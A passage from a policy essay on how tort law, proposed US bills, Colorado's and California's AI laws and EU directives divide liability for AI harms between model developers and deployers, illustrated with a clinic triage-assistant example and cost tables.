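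A reliable certificate would also let clinics see the fix, so a developer could charge for it. This would work without any legal protection for the clinic, provided the tests were good enough to distinguish the two assistants.

Ohio has tried a clear rule in another field, data security. Its Data Protection Act, in force since 2 November 2018, gives businesses an affirmative defense to certain lawsuits over data breaches if they maintain a cybersecurity program that meets recognized industry standards (Jones Day, 2018). What a business has to do depends partly on its size and resources. Compliance is voluntary, and the Goering Center's *Ohio’s new data protection act* (2019) contrasts this incentive with earlier laws that mainly punished businesses for failing to protect data.

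Consumer advocates objected that victims would bear the cost. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* argues that good security depends on a company's particular needs and current practices, and that a fixed list of steps encourages a race to the bottom. Because the Ohio defense protects the company that held the data, a victim may have nobody else to sue. It is still unclear how the law affects breaches. Researchers could start by comparing breach rates in Ohio and similar states before and after 2018, but businesses that adopt a framework may also detect and report more breaches, which could make a successful law look like a failure.

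Ohio's law doesn't provide a certificate, so a business that relies on the defense has to prove in court that its program met the standard, probably with expert witnesses. That would be expensive for a small clinic. A certificate would be much easier to prove, since the clinic could produce it early in the case.

The AI standards that such a certificate would need are mostly missing. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent", without common procedures or rules of conduct for auditors. They were arguing against an early version of AB 1405, so they had a reason to stress the gaps, but the gaps they describe might make a legislature hesitate to attach immunity to a certificate now.

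The law could give small clinics a clear rule without shielding them completely. It could presume that a clinic took reasonable care in choosing its assistant if an independent auditor had tested that version on secret messages. The clinic would have to defend its choice of software only if the patient had evidence that it knew of a problem, which would spare it the part of the case it is least able to argue. It would still be liable for its own staffing, and ignoring a report of chest pain would still count against it. The developer would remain liable for defects the auditor missed.

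## Harms for which nobody pays

A deployer safe harbor works as intended only if the patient can collect from the developer instead of the clinic. But the developer may be outside the court's jurisdiction, unable to pay, or itself immune from liability, or the patient may be unable to prove what the developer did wrong. In these cases, protecting the clinic leaves the patient without compensation and can leave nobody with a legal reason to make the assistant safer.

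### Free models from abroad

Many American businesses now run models whose developers they have never dealt with. A November 2026 joint report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees attributes the spread of Chinese open-weight models in the United States to low prices, easy customization and performance close to that of leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Both companies told the investigators that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none.

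The chairmen are mainly concerned with national security, but the lack of payments also matters for liability. A foreign developer that gives its model away can't charge American users more for a safer one, and it may never have to pay them damages.

Suppose a clinic can choose between an American developer's triage assistant and one built on a free foreign model. The American assistant has the fix from the earlier example, and its developer includes the damages it expects to pay in its fee. The foreign model is cheap to run but lacks the fix, and its developer is beyond the practical reach of a lawsuit. No nurse reviews either assistant's rankings, so the yearly chance of a $1 million harm is 2 percent with the American assistant and 4 percent with the foreign model.

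| | American assistant | Free foreign model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost before damages | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected harm | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Total cost to everyone | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| Clinic's cost if it is immune | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Clinic's cost if it stands in for the absent developer | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| The same, if the clinic can pay at most $250,000 | $40,000 | $18,000 |

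Immunity gives the clinic a strong reason to pick the more dangerous model, because the American developer's fee includes the cost of accidents and the foreign developer's doesn't. The AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule, which makes the clinic liable for what an absent developer would have owed, reverses that incentive. The rule steers customers towards developers that have a reason to be careful, though it doesn't make the foreign developer any more careful. It fails if the clinic has few assets to lose.

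The clinic also has to know whose model it is running. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a business can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A duty to disclose the underlying model would let clinics weigh this risk before they buy. Switching models afterwards can be slow. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system.

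Title IV of the AI LEAD Act, as introduced in the US Senate, is meant to make foreign developers easier to sue. A foreign developer would have to name a permanent US resident as its agent for receiving lawsuits before making an AI system available in the country. The US Attorney General would keep a public register of these agents and could ask a court to stop an unregistered developer from deploying its systems. A court order would be a weak threat to a developer that has already published its model, since businesses can keep using the copies they downloaded.

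The agent only accepts legal papers. The developer would not have to post a bond, buy insurance or keep assets in the United States, and it could still argue that the court has no jurisdiction over it.

Registration could even leave the patient worse off. Suppose the foreign developer names an agent, appears in court and has plenty of money at home. If the clinic neither misused nor modified the assistant, the court would probably have to dismiss the clinic. If the developer then loses and refuses to pay, the patient has to enforce the judgment abroad, and Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments. The stand-in rule may not help, because it applies when the developer is not a party to the case. Congress could close this gap by requiring a bond, or by letting the court bring the clinic back into the case if the judgment goes unpaid, much as Illinois courts can bring back a retailer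 when the manufacturer can't pay.

Open release also weakens claims against American developers. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability covers only commercial sale or distribution, so it almost certainly doesn't apply to a model that a developer releases openly with no commercial motive. Negligence law still applies, but causation can be harder to prove. If a criminal carries out a cyberattack with a model hosted on the developer's servers, the developer's logs might show who used it and how. If the criminal uses a downloaded copy, the victims may never be able to prove which model it was. Because victims must prove causation, developers benefit from choosing the riskier form of release, although a developer that chose it without good reason would be more likely to be found careless.

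A user can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, which the chairmen say takes a few thousand dollars of computing. The AI LEAD Act would spare the developer strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". But that term excludes changes the developer could reasonably have anticipated, and anyone who publishes a model today can anticipate that users may remove its safeguards.

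### Harms without a provable defect

A foundation model is usually one part of someone else's product. Under the component-parts rule, which the court applied to Google in *Garcia*, the maker of a part is normally not liable unless the part was defective or the maker helped integrate it. The rationale in the Restatement (Third) of Torts is that a component maker would otherwise have to supervise designs it had no role in.

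That is sensible for a company that makes screws, but harder to apply to a model with no particular purpose. A tendency to reassure people may be harmless in a travel assistant and dangerous in triage. The model's developer can say that the model works well in general, and the software company that built the triage assistant can say that it reasonably relied on the developer's test results. If the clinic is immune, the patient may have to pay experts to answer both arguments.

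The component-parts rule also discourages developers from helping deployers test their products. A developer that sends engineers to test the triage assistant with the software company may be "substantially participating" in its design, a risk that a rival avoids by selling access and asking no questions. The AI LEAD Act has no such rule and treats the model as a product in its own right, so it would remove some of the rival's advantage, though the patient would still have to show that the model was defective.

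A claim of careless design normally requires proof that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is hard to show for a model. The bill waives this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The court may also infer a defect from the kind of accident, unless something else was the sole cause. A missing nurse at the clinic would therefore not defeat the inference if the assistant also contributed. But good nurses miss some heart attacks too, so the developer could argue that one wrong ranking doesn't point to a defect.

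Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let juries draw a similar inference in ordinary negligence cases. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. He suggests several tests for a malfunction:

- The model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person had done it.
- It violated a clear expectation of safety that society holds.
- It acted against the developer's own specific intentions, or against intentions that a careful developer would have had.

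His main examples are chatbots that encourage suicide or endorse a psychotic user's delusions.

If the triage patient reported "crushing chest pain and a numb left arm" and the assistant ranked the message as routine, the assistant plainly malfunctioned under the second test. If the patient described the pain as indigestion, the doctrine probably wouldn't help.

One objection is that making cases easier to win gives injured people less reason to look for evidence of what happened inside the company. Ramakrishnan replies that evidence of serious wrongdoing still raises the damages, and that the first suits against OpenAI already include detailed allegations about rushed safety testing. He adds that requiring more evidence is hard on injured people in this field because many independent experts used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, or rely on them for access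 to models.

Patients who rely on the doctrine must still prove causation, and even a strong claim can fail on that point. Suppose the developer carelessly left out the fix and the clinics have no nurses. Across the 100 clinics, about four patients a year suffer serious harm, and the fix would have spared two of them, but nobody can tell which two. Each patient can show only an even chance that the fix would have helped, and a civil claim normally requires more than that. All four could lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the harm it could have prevented.

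Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happened, a jury may find that the act caused it. All four patients might then win, and the developer would pay $4 million for $2 million of preventable harm. Awarding each patient half their loss would make the developer pay the right total, but two patients would be undercompensated and the other two would be paid for harm the fix would not have prevented.

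### Catastrophes larger than the company

A developer can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The company can choose among three levels of precaution, and the table also includes the expected costs calculated from his figures.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
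|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

The comprehensive precautions are by far the best for society, but the company would choose the basic ones. Under strict liability, the comprehensive precautions would be its cheapest option only if it had at least about $37.5 billion in assets.

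Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a careful company can escape liability altogether. If a court accepted the advanced precautions as reasonable care, the company would spend $50 million on them to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. But if the court demanded the comprehensive precautions, complying would cost $200 million, and the company would do better to take the basic ones and risk bankruptcy.

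Moving liability from deployers to a developer that already stands to lose everything would give that developer no more reason to prevent harm, and it would stop victims from collecting from the deployers. Liability can even make matters worse after a disaster, because a developer that expects a ruinous judgment may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make officers and directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent experts to investigate such risks. Legislatures could also add damages beyond the victims' losses, though that would have little effect on a company that can't even cover those losses. He concludes that no liability rule is enough, and that the law must require precautions before any harm occurs.

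The same problem occurs on a smaller scale. Suppose the software company behind the triage assistant has $3 million, and one faulty update leads to ten missed heart attacks at ten clinics. The AI LEAD Act makes the court ask whether the company can pay "any likely judgment". If courts apply that test to each case separately, the company could look able to pay in all ten, and all ten clinics could leave the lawsuits, even though the money would run out after three patients. Courts should count the other pending claims when they apply the test.

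### What insurers will cover

Insurance could pay victims when the developer or the clinic can't, but insurers are starting to withdraw cover. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI with a January 2026 edition date. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports that the exclusions define the technology as any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. That definition includes almost any product built on a large language model.

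Berkley, another insurer, wrote its own AI exclusion and labeled it "absolute". The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports this and adds that cyber or property policies may still cover some business losses involving AI. Fenwick, another law firm, finds that insurers are replacing vague wording with explicit terms, which more often exclude AI than cover it.

It is harder to tell how many businesses have lost cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported in July that a Verisk executive who helped to write the exclusions did not know how many insurers were using them. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force. No "admitted" product (one that state regulators have approved) replaced the lost cover. By November the exclusions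 were spreading through general liability policies and policies for professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). If a policy does not mention AI, the business and its insurer may end up disputing the claim, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

Under the stand-in rule, a clinic might owe a patient $1 million for a defect in a foreign developer's software and have no insurance that covers it. Malpractice policies normally cover mistakes in care, so the clinic's malpractice insurer might refuse to pay. The clinic's general liability policy might exclude the claim because it involves generative AI. A small clinic might then go bankrupt instead of paying the patient.

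An uninsured clinic has more reason to be careful if it has money to lose. Legislators could require software companies and clinics to carry insurance for AI injuries, which would guarantee the patient some payment and let insurers insist on precautions such as a nurse. Insurers could realistically cover a missed heart attack, but probably none would cover the $200 billion catastrophe.

### When developers have a shield too

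Some bills would protect developers instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors in an AI product when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish two documents before release and keep them current:

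- a model card, which describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations
- a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the model's behavior, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety

It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

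The developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new failure. Suppose it learns on 1 March that the triage assistant misreads an abbreviation, and the assistant misses a heart attack on 20 March. Even if the developer has told nobody, it is immune unless its conduct was reckless.

The bill is based on the idea that professionals can judge a tool if they have enough information, and that they should answer for the result. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) emphasizes that doctors and lawyers would keep their duty to check what the AI produces. That could improve safety through the market, because a liable clinic that can compare published test results should be willing to pay for improvements.

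A deployer safe harbor relies on the opposite arrangement. Suppose both were law. The safe harbor would protect any clinic that followed the developer's terms, and those terms would require a nurse to review each ranking. The table shows who would be liable for a heart attack that the fix would have caught.

| | Clinic keeps to the terms | Clinic breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer safe harbor only | Developer | Clinic |
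| Deployer safe harbor and RISE Act | Nobody | Clinic |

With both shields in place, the fix would not reduce the damages the developer pays, however many clinics complied. A protected clinic would also have no reason to pay extra for the fix, so the published test results would have little effect on the price. If nobody read the message, the developer might lose its immunity because no professional had used the tool, but under these terms the clinic would be in breach and liable.

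Passing the AI LEAD Act alongside the RISE Act might not solve the problem. The patient could argue that an immune developer "cannot otherwise be made to answer for the harm", so the clinic is liable in its place. The clinic could reply that it owes only what the developer would have owed, which is nothing. A negligence claim against the clinic would probably survive under state law, but it wouldn't help a patient whose nurse had done her job well.

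No such conflict is imminent. As of April 2026, the RISE Act had no cosponsors and had not advanced since its introduction, according to AIP's bill tracker, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*.

An Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), would have protected developers from liability for much larger harms. Under the bill, the developer of a frontier model "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a transparency report. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million in computing costs. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction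 or through the model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a person.

A developer could therefore be liable for 99 deaths but not for 100. The safe harbor's defenders could point out that no developer can pay in full for a large enough catastrophe, but the victims in Ramakrishnan's example would still lose their claim to the company's $5 billion, and the company would lose its $50 million incentive to take the basic precautions instead of none. The developer would also write its own safety protocol, so it could choose one that was easy to follow.

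Suppose an AI agent built on such a model runs a water utility's pumps and poisons a town without anyone intervening. If the developer had published its documents and a safe harbor protected the utility for following the usage terms, the victims would have to prove recklessness or rely on their own insurance and public aid.

Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI supported SB 3444. The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May without a vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The legislature instead passed SB 315, an audit law that contains no such shield but, according to CNHI, creates no civil liability either.

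### Several agents and no single cause

Responsibility is hardest to assign when several AI systems contribute to a harm. Suppose a clinic uses three agents from three developers. The triage assistant marks a message about chest discomfort "see soon". The scheduling agent treats "soon" as within a week. The third agent sends the patient a friendly note saying that the clinic will be in touch. The patient is reassured, stays home and has a heart attack.

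Each agent did roughly what its documentation described, and a small change to any of them could have prevented the harm. The triage assistant could have marked the message "today", the scheduler could have asked what "soon" meant, and the note could have listed symptoms that require an ambulance. To win, the patient has to show that a particular developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Each developer can blame the other two, so each expects to pay little and has little reason to add a precaution.

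Only the clinic chose this combination and could have tested the agents together. A safe harbor that depends on whether the clinic used each product as intended would shield it from liability. The patient could argue that the clinic became a developer by designing a new system out of the three agents, but the AI LEAD Act doesn't settle this.

Courts have dealt before with harms that could not be traced to a particular company. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, but they could not identify who had made the pills. California's highest court let them recover damages from each maker according to its share of the market. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it caused.

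Dividing liability by market share works when the products are interchangeable. It doesn't suit the clinic's three agents, which did different jobs. It might suit a cyberattack in which the criminal could have used any of several similar open-weight models, but a court would struggle to calculate the shares. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures would not show how widely businesses use the models.

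Another remedy is to shift the burden of proof. Ramakrishnan cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. Nobody saw what happened. California's highest court made the motel prove that its failures had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. Similarly, if the clinic and the developers had kept no records of what their agents did, a court could make them explain it.

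That would give all of them a reason to keep logs, but the clinic is in the best position to do so because messages between the agents pass through its systems. Lawmakers could therefore make a complete log a condition of the safe harbor. To leave the lawsuit, a clinic would first have to hand over what each agent had received and sent, which the patient needs as evidence against the developers.

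## Other ways to divide liability between developer and deployer

Most alternatives to a deployer safe harbor let a patient sue both companies, so the patient can still collect something from the clinic that deployed the model if the developer is bankrupt or out of reach. Both companies then have some reason to be careful, and the strength of that reason depends on how the law divides the damages.

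### Colorado's division by fault

Colorado's SB 26-189 passed the state Senate 34 to 1 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), it drops the most controversial parts of the 2024 law it replaces, including a duty of reasonable care, risk-management programs and impact assessments. The new Act mainly requires companies to share information. A developer has to tell its customers a system's intended uses and limitations, what categories of data it used for training, and how to monitor the system and review its output. It also has to notify them of material updates within a reasonable time. A clinic that learned the assistant now reads abbreviations differently could warn its nurses, and would have less excuse if it didn't.

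Limits on enforcement weaken these duties. An injured person can't sue over missing documentation. Until 2030, the attorney general normally has to give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The Act divides liability only in lawsuits claiming unlawful discrimination under state law. Suppose the assistant ranks messages in poor English too low, and a patient who waited two days for care sues for discrimination based on national origin. The court has to divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. If the damages are $200,000 and the developer is 70 percent at fault because it knew of the weakness and left it in place, the developer owes $140,000. The clinic owes the other $60,000 because it read the warning and did nothing.

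The rule is lopsided because the developer owes nothing for uses it didn't intend, but a clinic that used the system as intended is still liable for its own acts and omissions. An earlier version seems to have been closer to a safe harbor. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), Governor Jared Polis released language in March 2026 that would have made the developer liable if its customer used the tool as designed, and the customer liable if it modified the tool or used it in an unintended way. Under the enacted version, a careful clinic can be less certain of avoiding liability, though careless clinics also get less protection.

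Contracts can't easily undo the division. The Act voids any clause that shifts a company's liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other company. A developer may still require its customer to cover liability from uses the developer didn't intend, but only if the developer supplied the documentation the Act requires, which gives it a reason to write that documentation. The Act doesn't restrict such clauses outside discrimination cases. If the patient whose heart attack the assistant missed sued a model developer, the developer could pass the liability to its customer under an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's 2025 business terms.

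The Act's documentation duties don't apply to healthcare providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to their contractors, except in employment decisions. The software company that sells the triage assistant is probably such a contractor, so the Act wouldn't require it to document anything for the clinics. The fault rule is in a section that the exemption doesn't mention, so the clinic and the software company could still share the blame. However, the exemption does cover the section that defines the Act's terms, so lawyers will probably argue about what the fault rule means without those definitions.

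### Why fault works better than fixed shares

Suppose courts applied Colorado's approach to the missed heart attacks, and treated the developer's fix and the clinic's nurse as the care each party owed. A party that took care would then pay nothing, and if neither did, the two would split the damages.

Without the fix or the nurses, the 100 clinics in the earlier example cause $4 million of expected harm a year. Let s be the developer's share of the blame when both sides are careless. The fix saves the developer s × $4 million and costs $0.5 million, so it is worthwhile if s is more than 12.5 percent. Each clinic expects to pay (1 − s) × $40,000 in liability and can avoid this by paying a nurse $10,000, so it employs one if s is less than 75 percent. If only one party is careless, that party bears the whole loss, so either precaution saves much more than it costs.

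Under a fixed split, by contrast, each party pays its share however careful it was, so the thresholds from the earlier examples apply. The developer makes the fix only if it bears at least a quarter of the harm, and a clinic employs the nurse only if it bears at least two thirds.

| How the law divides damages | Developer makes the fix if its share is | Clinics employ nurses if the developer's share is |
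|---|---|---|
| By fault, with careful parties paying nothing | More than 12.5% | Less than 75% |
| Fixed shares, whatever the parties did | More than 25% | Less than 33% |

A fault rule therefore produces both precautions over a much wider range of splits, which matters because nobody can predict exactly how a jury will apportion blame. It also works better than a safe harbor when deployers break the terms. If every clinic lost its safe harbor protection by skipping the required review, the developer would owe nothing and have no reason to make the fix. Under the fault rule with an even split, the developer would still save $2 million by making it.

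The calculation assumes that a court can tell whether the developer took proper care. If it can't, the developer's share may fall towards zero. Like any liability rule, this one does little if few injured patients recover damages. When everyone is careful, patients bear the remaining $0.5 million of harm a year, as they always do under negligence.

### Colorado's draft rules and the xAI lawsuit

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, has to adopt rules on some parts of the Act before 1 January (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, Colorado Attorney General, 2026). His office published a draft in August and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. He asked the public, among other questions, how to divide duties when a business relies on a tool that its vendor operates (Ogletree Deakins, 2026).

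The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), answers part of that question with the concept of a "midstream developer", a company that builds another company's system into its own product, as the software company does with the triage assistant. The draft's example is a company that builds an application on other companies' large language models. A midstream developer must obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on.

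The duty could produce very little documentation. Under the Act, a developer owes documentation only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for consequential decisions. The maker of a general-purpose model that did none of these things need not hand over anything, and the draft requires the company in the middle to obtain documents only "to the extent possible". The business with the most to learn about the model would then receive little information about it.

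The revised draft presumes that software materially influenced a human's decision if the software's output concerned the person affected, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the outcome was consistent with it. The business can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this treats correlation as causation. A trained reviewer who reaches the right answer alone will often agree with accurate software.

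That is a fair point about any single decision, but reviewers often accept an AI system's mistakes, and if a reviewer always agrees with the system, the record doesn't show whether they read the file. Asking the business for evidence of independent review seems reasonable, since only the business can keep it. The definition also affects who pays, because a developer shares liability under the Act only if its software materially influenced the decision. If courts followed the narrower test the Chamber prefers, some deployers would escape the Act's notice duties but lose the chance to share damages with the developer.

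The Chamber also opposed a presumption that deployers know where their vendors get personal data, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. Other business groups, including technology and banking associations, objected to the timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. A delay would affect paperwork more than liability, because courts can apply the fault rule without regulations.

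Consumer groups had the opposite complaint. EPIC, a privacy organization, commented jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. Writing in *A view from DC* on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected the Act to take effect on 1 January. He noted that it covers nonprofits and has no exemption for small organizations.

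The Act could still face a constitutional challenge. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law, claiming that it compels speech, burdens interstate commerce, is too vague and violates equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the suit (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). On 27 April the court paused the case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the state may not investigate violations of the 2024 law that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's expected request for an injunction.

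The order allowed xAI to file a new motion or an amended complaint once the legislature replaced the law, and the legislature did so in May. It is unclear how much of the suit will survive. A compelled-speech claim could still target the duty to document, but it would be much harder to bring against the fault rule, which doesn't require anyone to say anything.

### Joint liability along the supply chain

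The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026, would protect the injured person first and divide the liability afterwards. It treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. If a defective model causes harm, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause would be jointly and severally liable. A patient could collect the full $1 million from the clinic, which could then recover part of it from the developer.

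The bill doesn't require the clinic to have been careless. A clinic whose nurse read the message promptly and agreed with the ranking could arguably still be a proximate cause of the harm, because it chose the assistant and relied on it. The clinic would then have to pay the damages and try to recover money from the developer. The bill limits each company's liability "to the extent" that its conduct caused the harm, and a court might read that phrase as reducing the amount each company owes. That reading would defeat much of the purpose of joint liability.

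To divide the damages among the defendants, the court weighs how much each one contributed to the harm, how much its decisions contributed to the defect, what it knew about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. Not having a nurse would increase a clinic's share. The result falls between the fixed split and the fault rule in the table above, because a careful defendant can reduce its share but can't be sure of reducing it to zero. A clinic that expects to bear a fifth of the loss whatever it does has too little reason to pay for a nurse.

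Joint liability has more influence on which model a clinic buys. A clinic that might have to pay for a defect in an absent developer's model should prefer a supplier that can reimburse it. The model bill could arguably go further and treat a clinic as the manufacturer if it downloads a free foreign model and runs it on its own computers, because the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. A small clinic would not expect this, and legislators who adopt the bill should decide whether they intend that result.

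The bill also removes some ways a developer can avoid liability under other rules. The developer has to prove that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning doesn't count, and neither does a change the developer should have known its release would enable, such as removing safeguards from a downloadable model. Nobody in the supply chain may indemnify the developer, although the developer may indemnify others. The developer must keep its testing records and logs for at least six years, and if it fails to produce them, the court may draw conclusions against it.

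A developer couldn't easily use a review requirement to shift blame to the deployer. In deciding whether a model is defective, the court considers whether a person could realistically have understood and overridden it. A control that is impractical under working conditions doesn't by itself shield the developer from liability. If the terms required a nurse to check 300 messages a shift, the patient could use that number as evidence against the developer, whereas under a safe harbor the same term might make the clinic pay.

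The main weakness is the cost to careful deployers. Small clinics would bear the risk that the developer can't or won't reimburse them, and the expense of a second lawsuit to seek reimbursement. Insurance would help, but many insurers are excluding generative AI from coverage. The bill would burden deployers less if it exempted those that prove they were careful, or made them pay only after the patient had tried to collect from the developer.

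### Instructions and component makers in Europe

The European Union uses the developer's instructions in nearly the opposite way to a safe harbor. Its AI Act requires a business that uses a high-risk system to follow the instructions, and a regulator can fine the business if it doesn't. The business must also assign trained people to oversee the system, report serious risks to the supplier and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The high-risk list includes emergency patient triage, so the assistant would probably be covered.

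Following the instructions doesn't protect the clinic from a lawsuit by an injured patient. The AI Act gives the patient no right to damages, but a national court can treat a breach of the Act as evidence of fault. The clinic therefore has a reason to comply and a reason to take precautions that the instructions leave out. An immune clinic would lack the second reason. The developer writes the instructions, but it can't use an unrealistic instruction to escape its own duties, because the AI Act separately requires it to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively.

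These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for systems like emergency triage software. For AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it proposed August 2028 at the latest.

Compensation comes mainly from a different law, the new Product Liability Directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Assistants already on sale stay under the old rules unless someone modifies them substantially. The directive treats software as a product, whether installed or used online, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defects. This includes psychological injuries that a doctor would recognize as a medical condition.

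A foundation model inside another company's product is a component. If the model is defective and makes the triage assistant defective, the patient can claim the whole loss from either the software company or the model's developer. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other. As an exception, customers of small software component suppliers can agree by contract not to seek a contribution from them. Large model developers can't rely on that exception, but national law still governs much of what large companies agree between themselves.

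The clinic is normally not a defendant under the directive, because it neither made nor sold the assistant. In that sense, Europe already has a deployer safe harbor for defects, and the clinic doesn't have to follow any terms to qualify. But the clinic is still liable for its own carelessness under national law, and it counts as a manufacturer if it builds an assistant for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's. The clinic's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer pays in full and can then try to recover part of the money from the clinic where national law allows. This arrangement is good for patients. It also preserves the clinic's reason to employ a nurse, provided that manufacturers pursue their customers, which a company that wants to keep selling to clinics may prefer not to do.

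The directive also helps with some of the gaps that leave American patients without compensation. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim from its importer or its authorized representative in the EU. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a software company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the patient shows that it is likely.

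Europe has no matching law to make negligence claims against deployers easier. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Patients who blame the clinic still depend on their own country's law.

### California and Congress

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, removes only one defense. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. A clinic couldn't argue, as Air Canada did, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and neither could the company that trained the model. This prevents them from leaving a patient with nobody to sue by both blaming the software.

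Barring the defense that an AI acted autonomously does little to divide the damages between developer and deployer. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. Because developers can't fully predict how their models will behave, one that can't plead autonomy may make nearly the same argument by pleading that the output was unforeseeable. The Future of Life Institute's model bill is stricter because it also bars the defense that a model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

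Since AB 316 leaves the rest of the law in place, the fault calculation above roughly applies to California too. If the developer can't pay, California law makes a careless clinic liable for all the patient's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only for its own share of damages for pain and suffering. A careful clinic owes nothing, and the patient bears any losses that remain unpaid.

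Another California rule works more like a conditional safe harbor, although it concerns regulation rather than damages. The state's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only if a business uses the output without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A large employer can therefore avoid the regulations by giving applications to such a reviewer. This is a better incentive than a rule that accepts any signature, provided the state can tell whether a real review took place.

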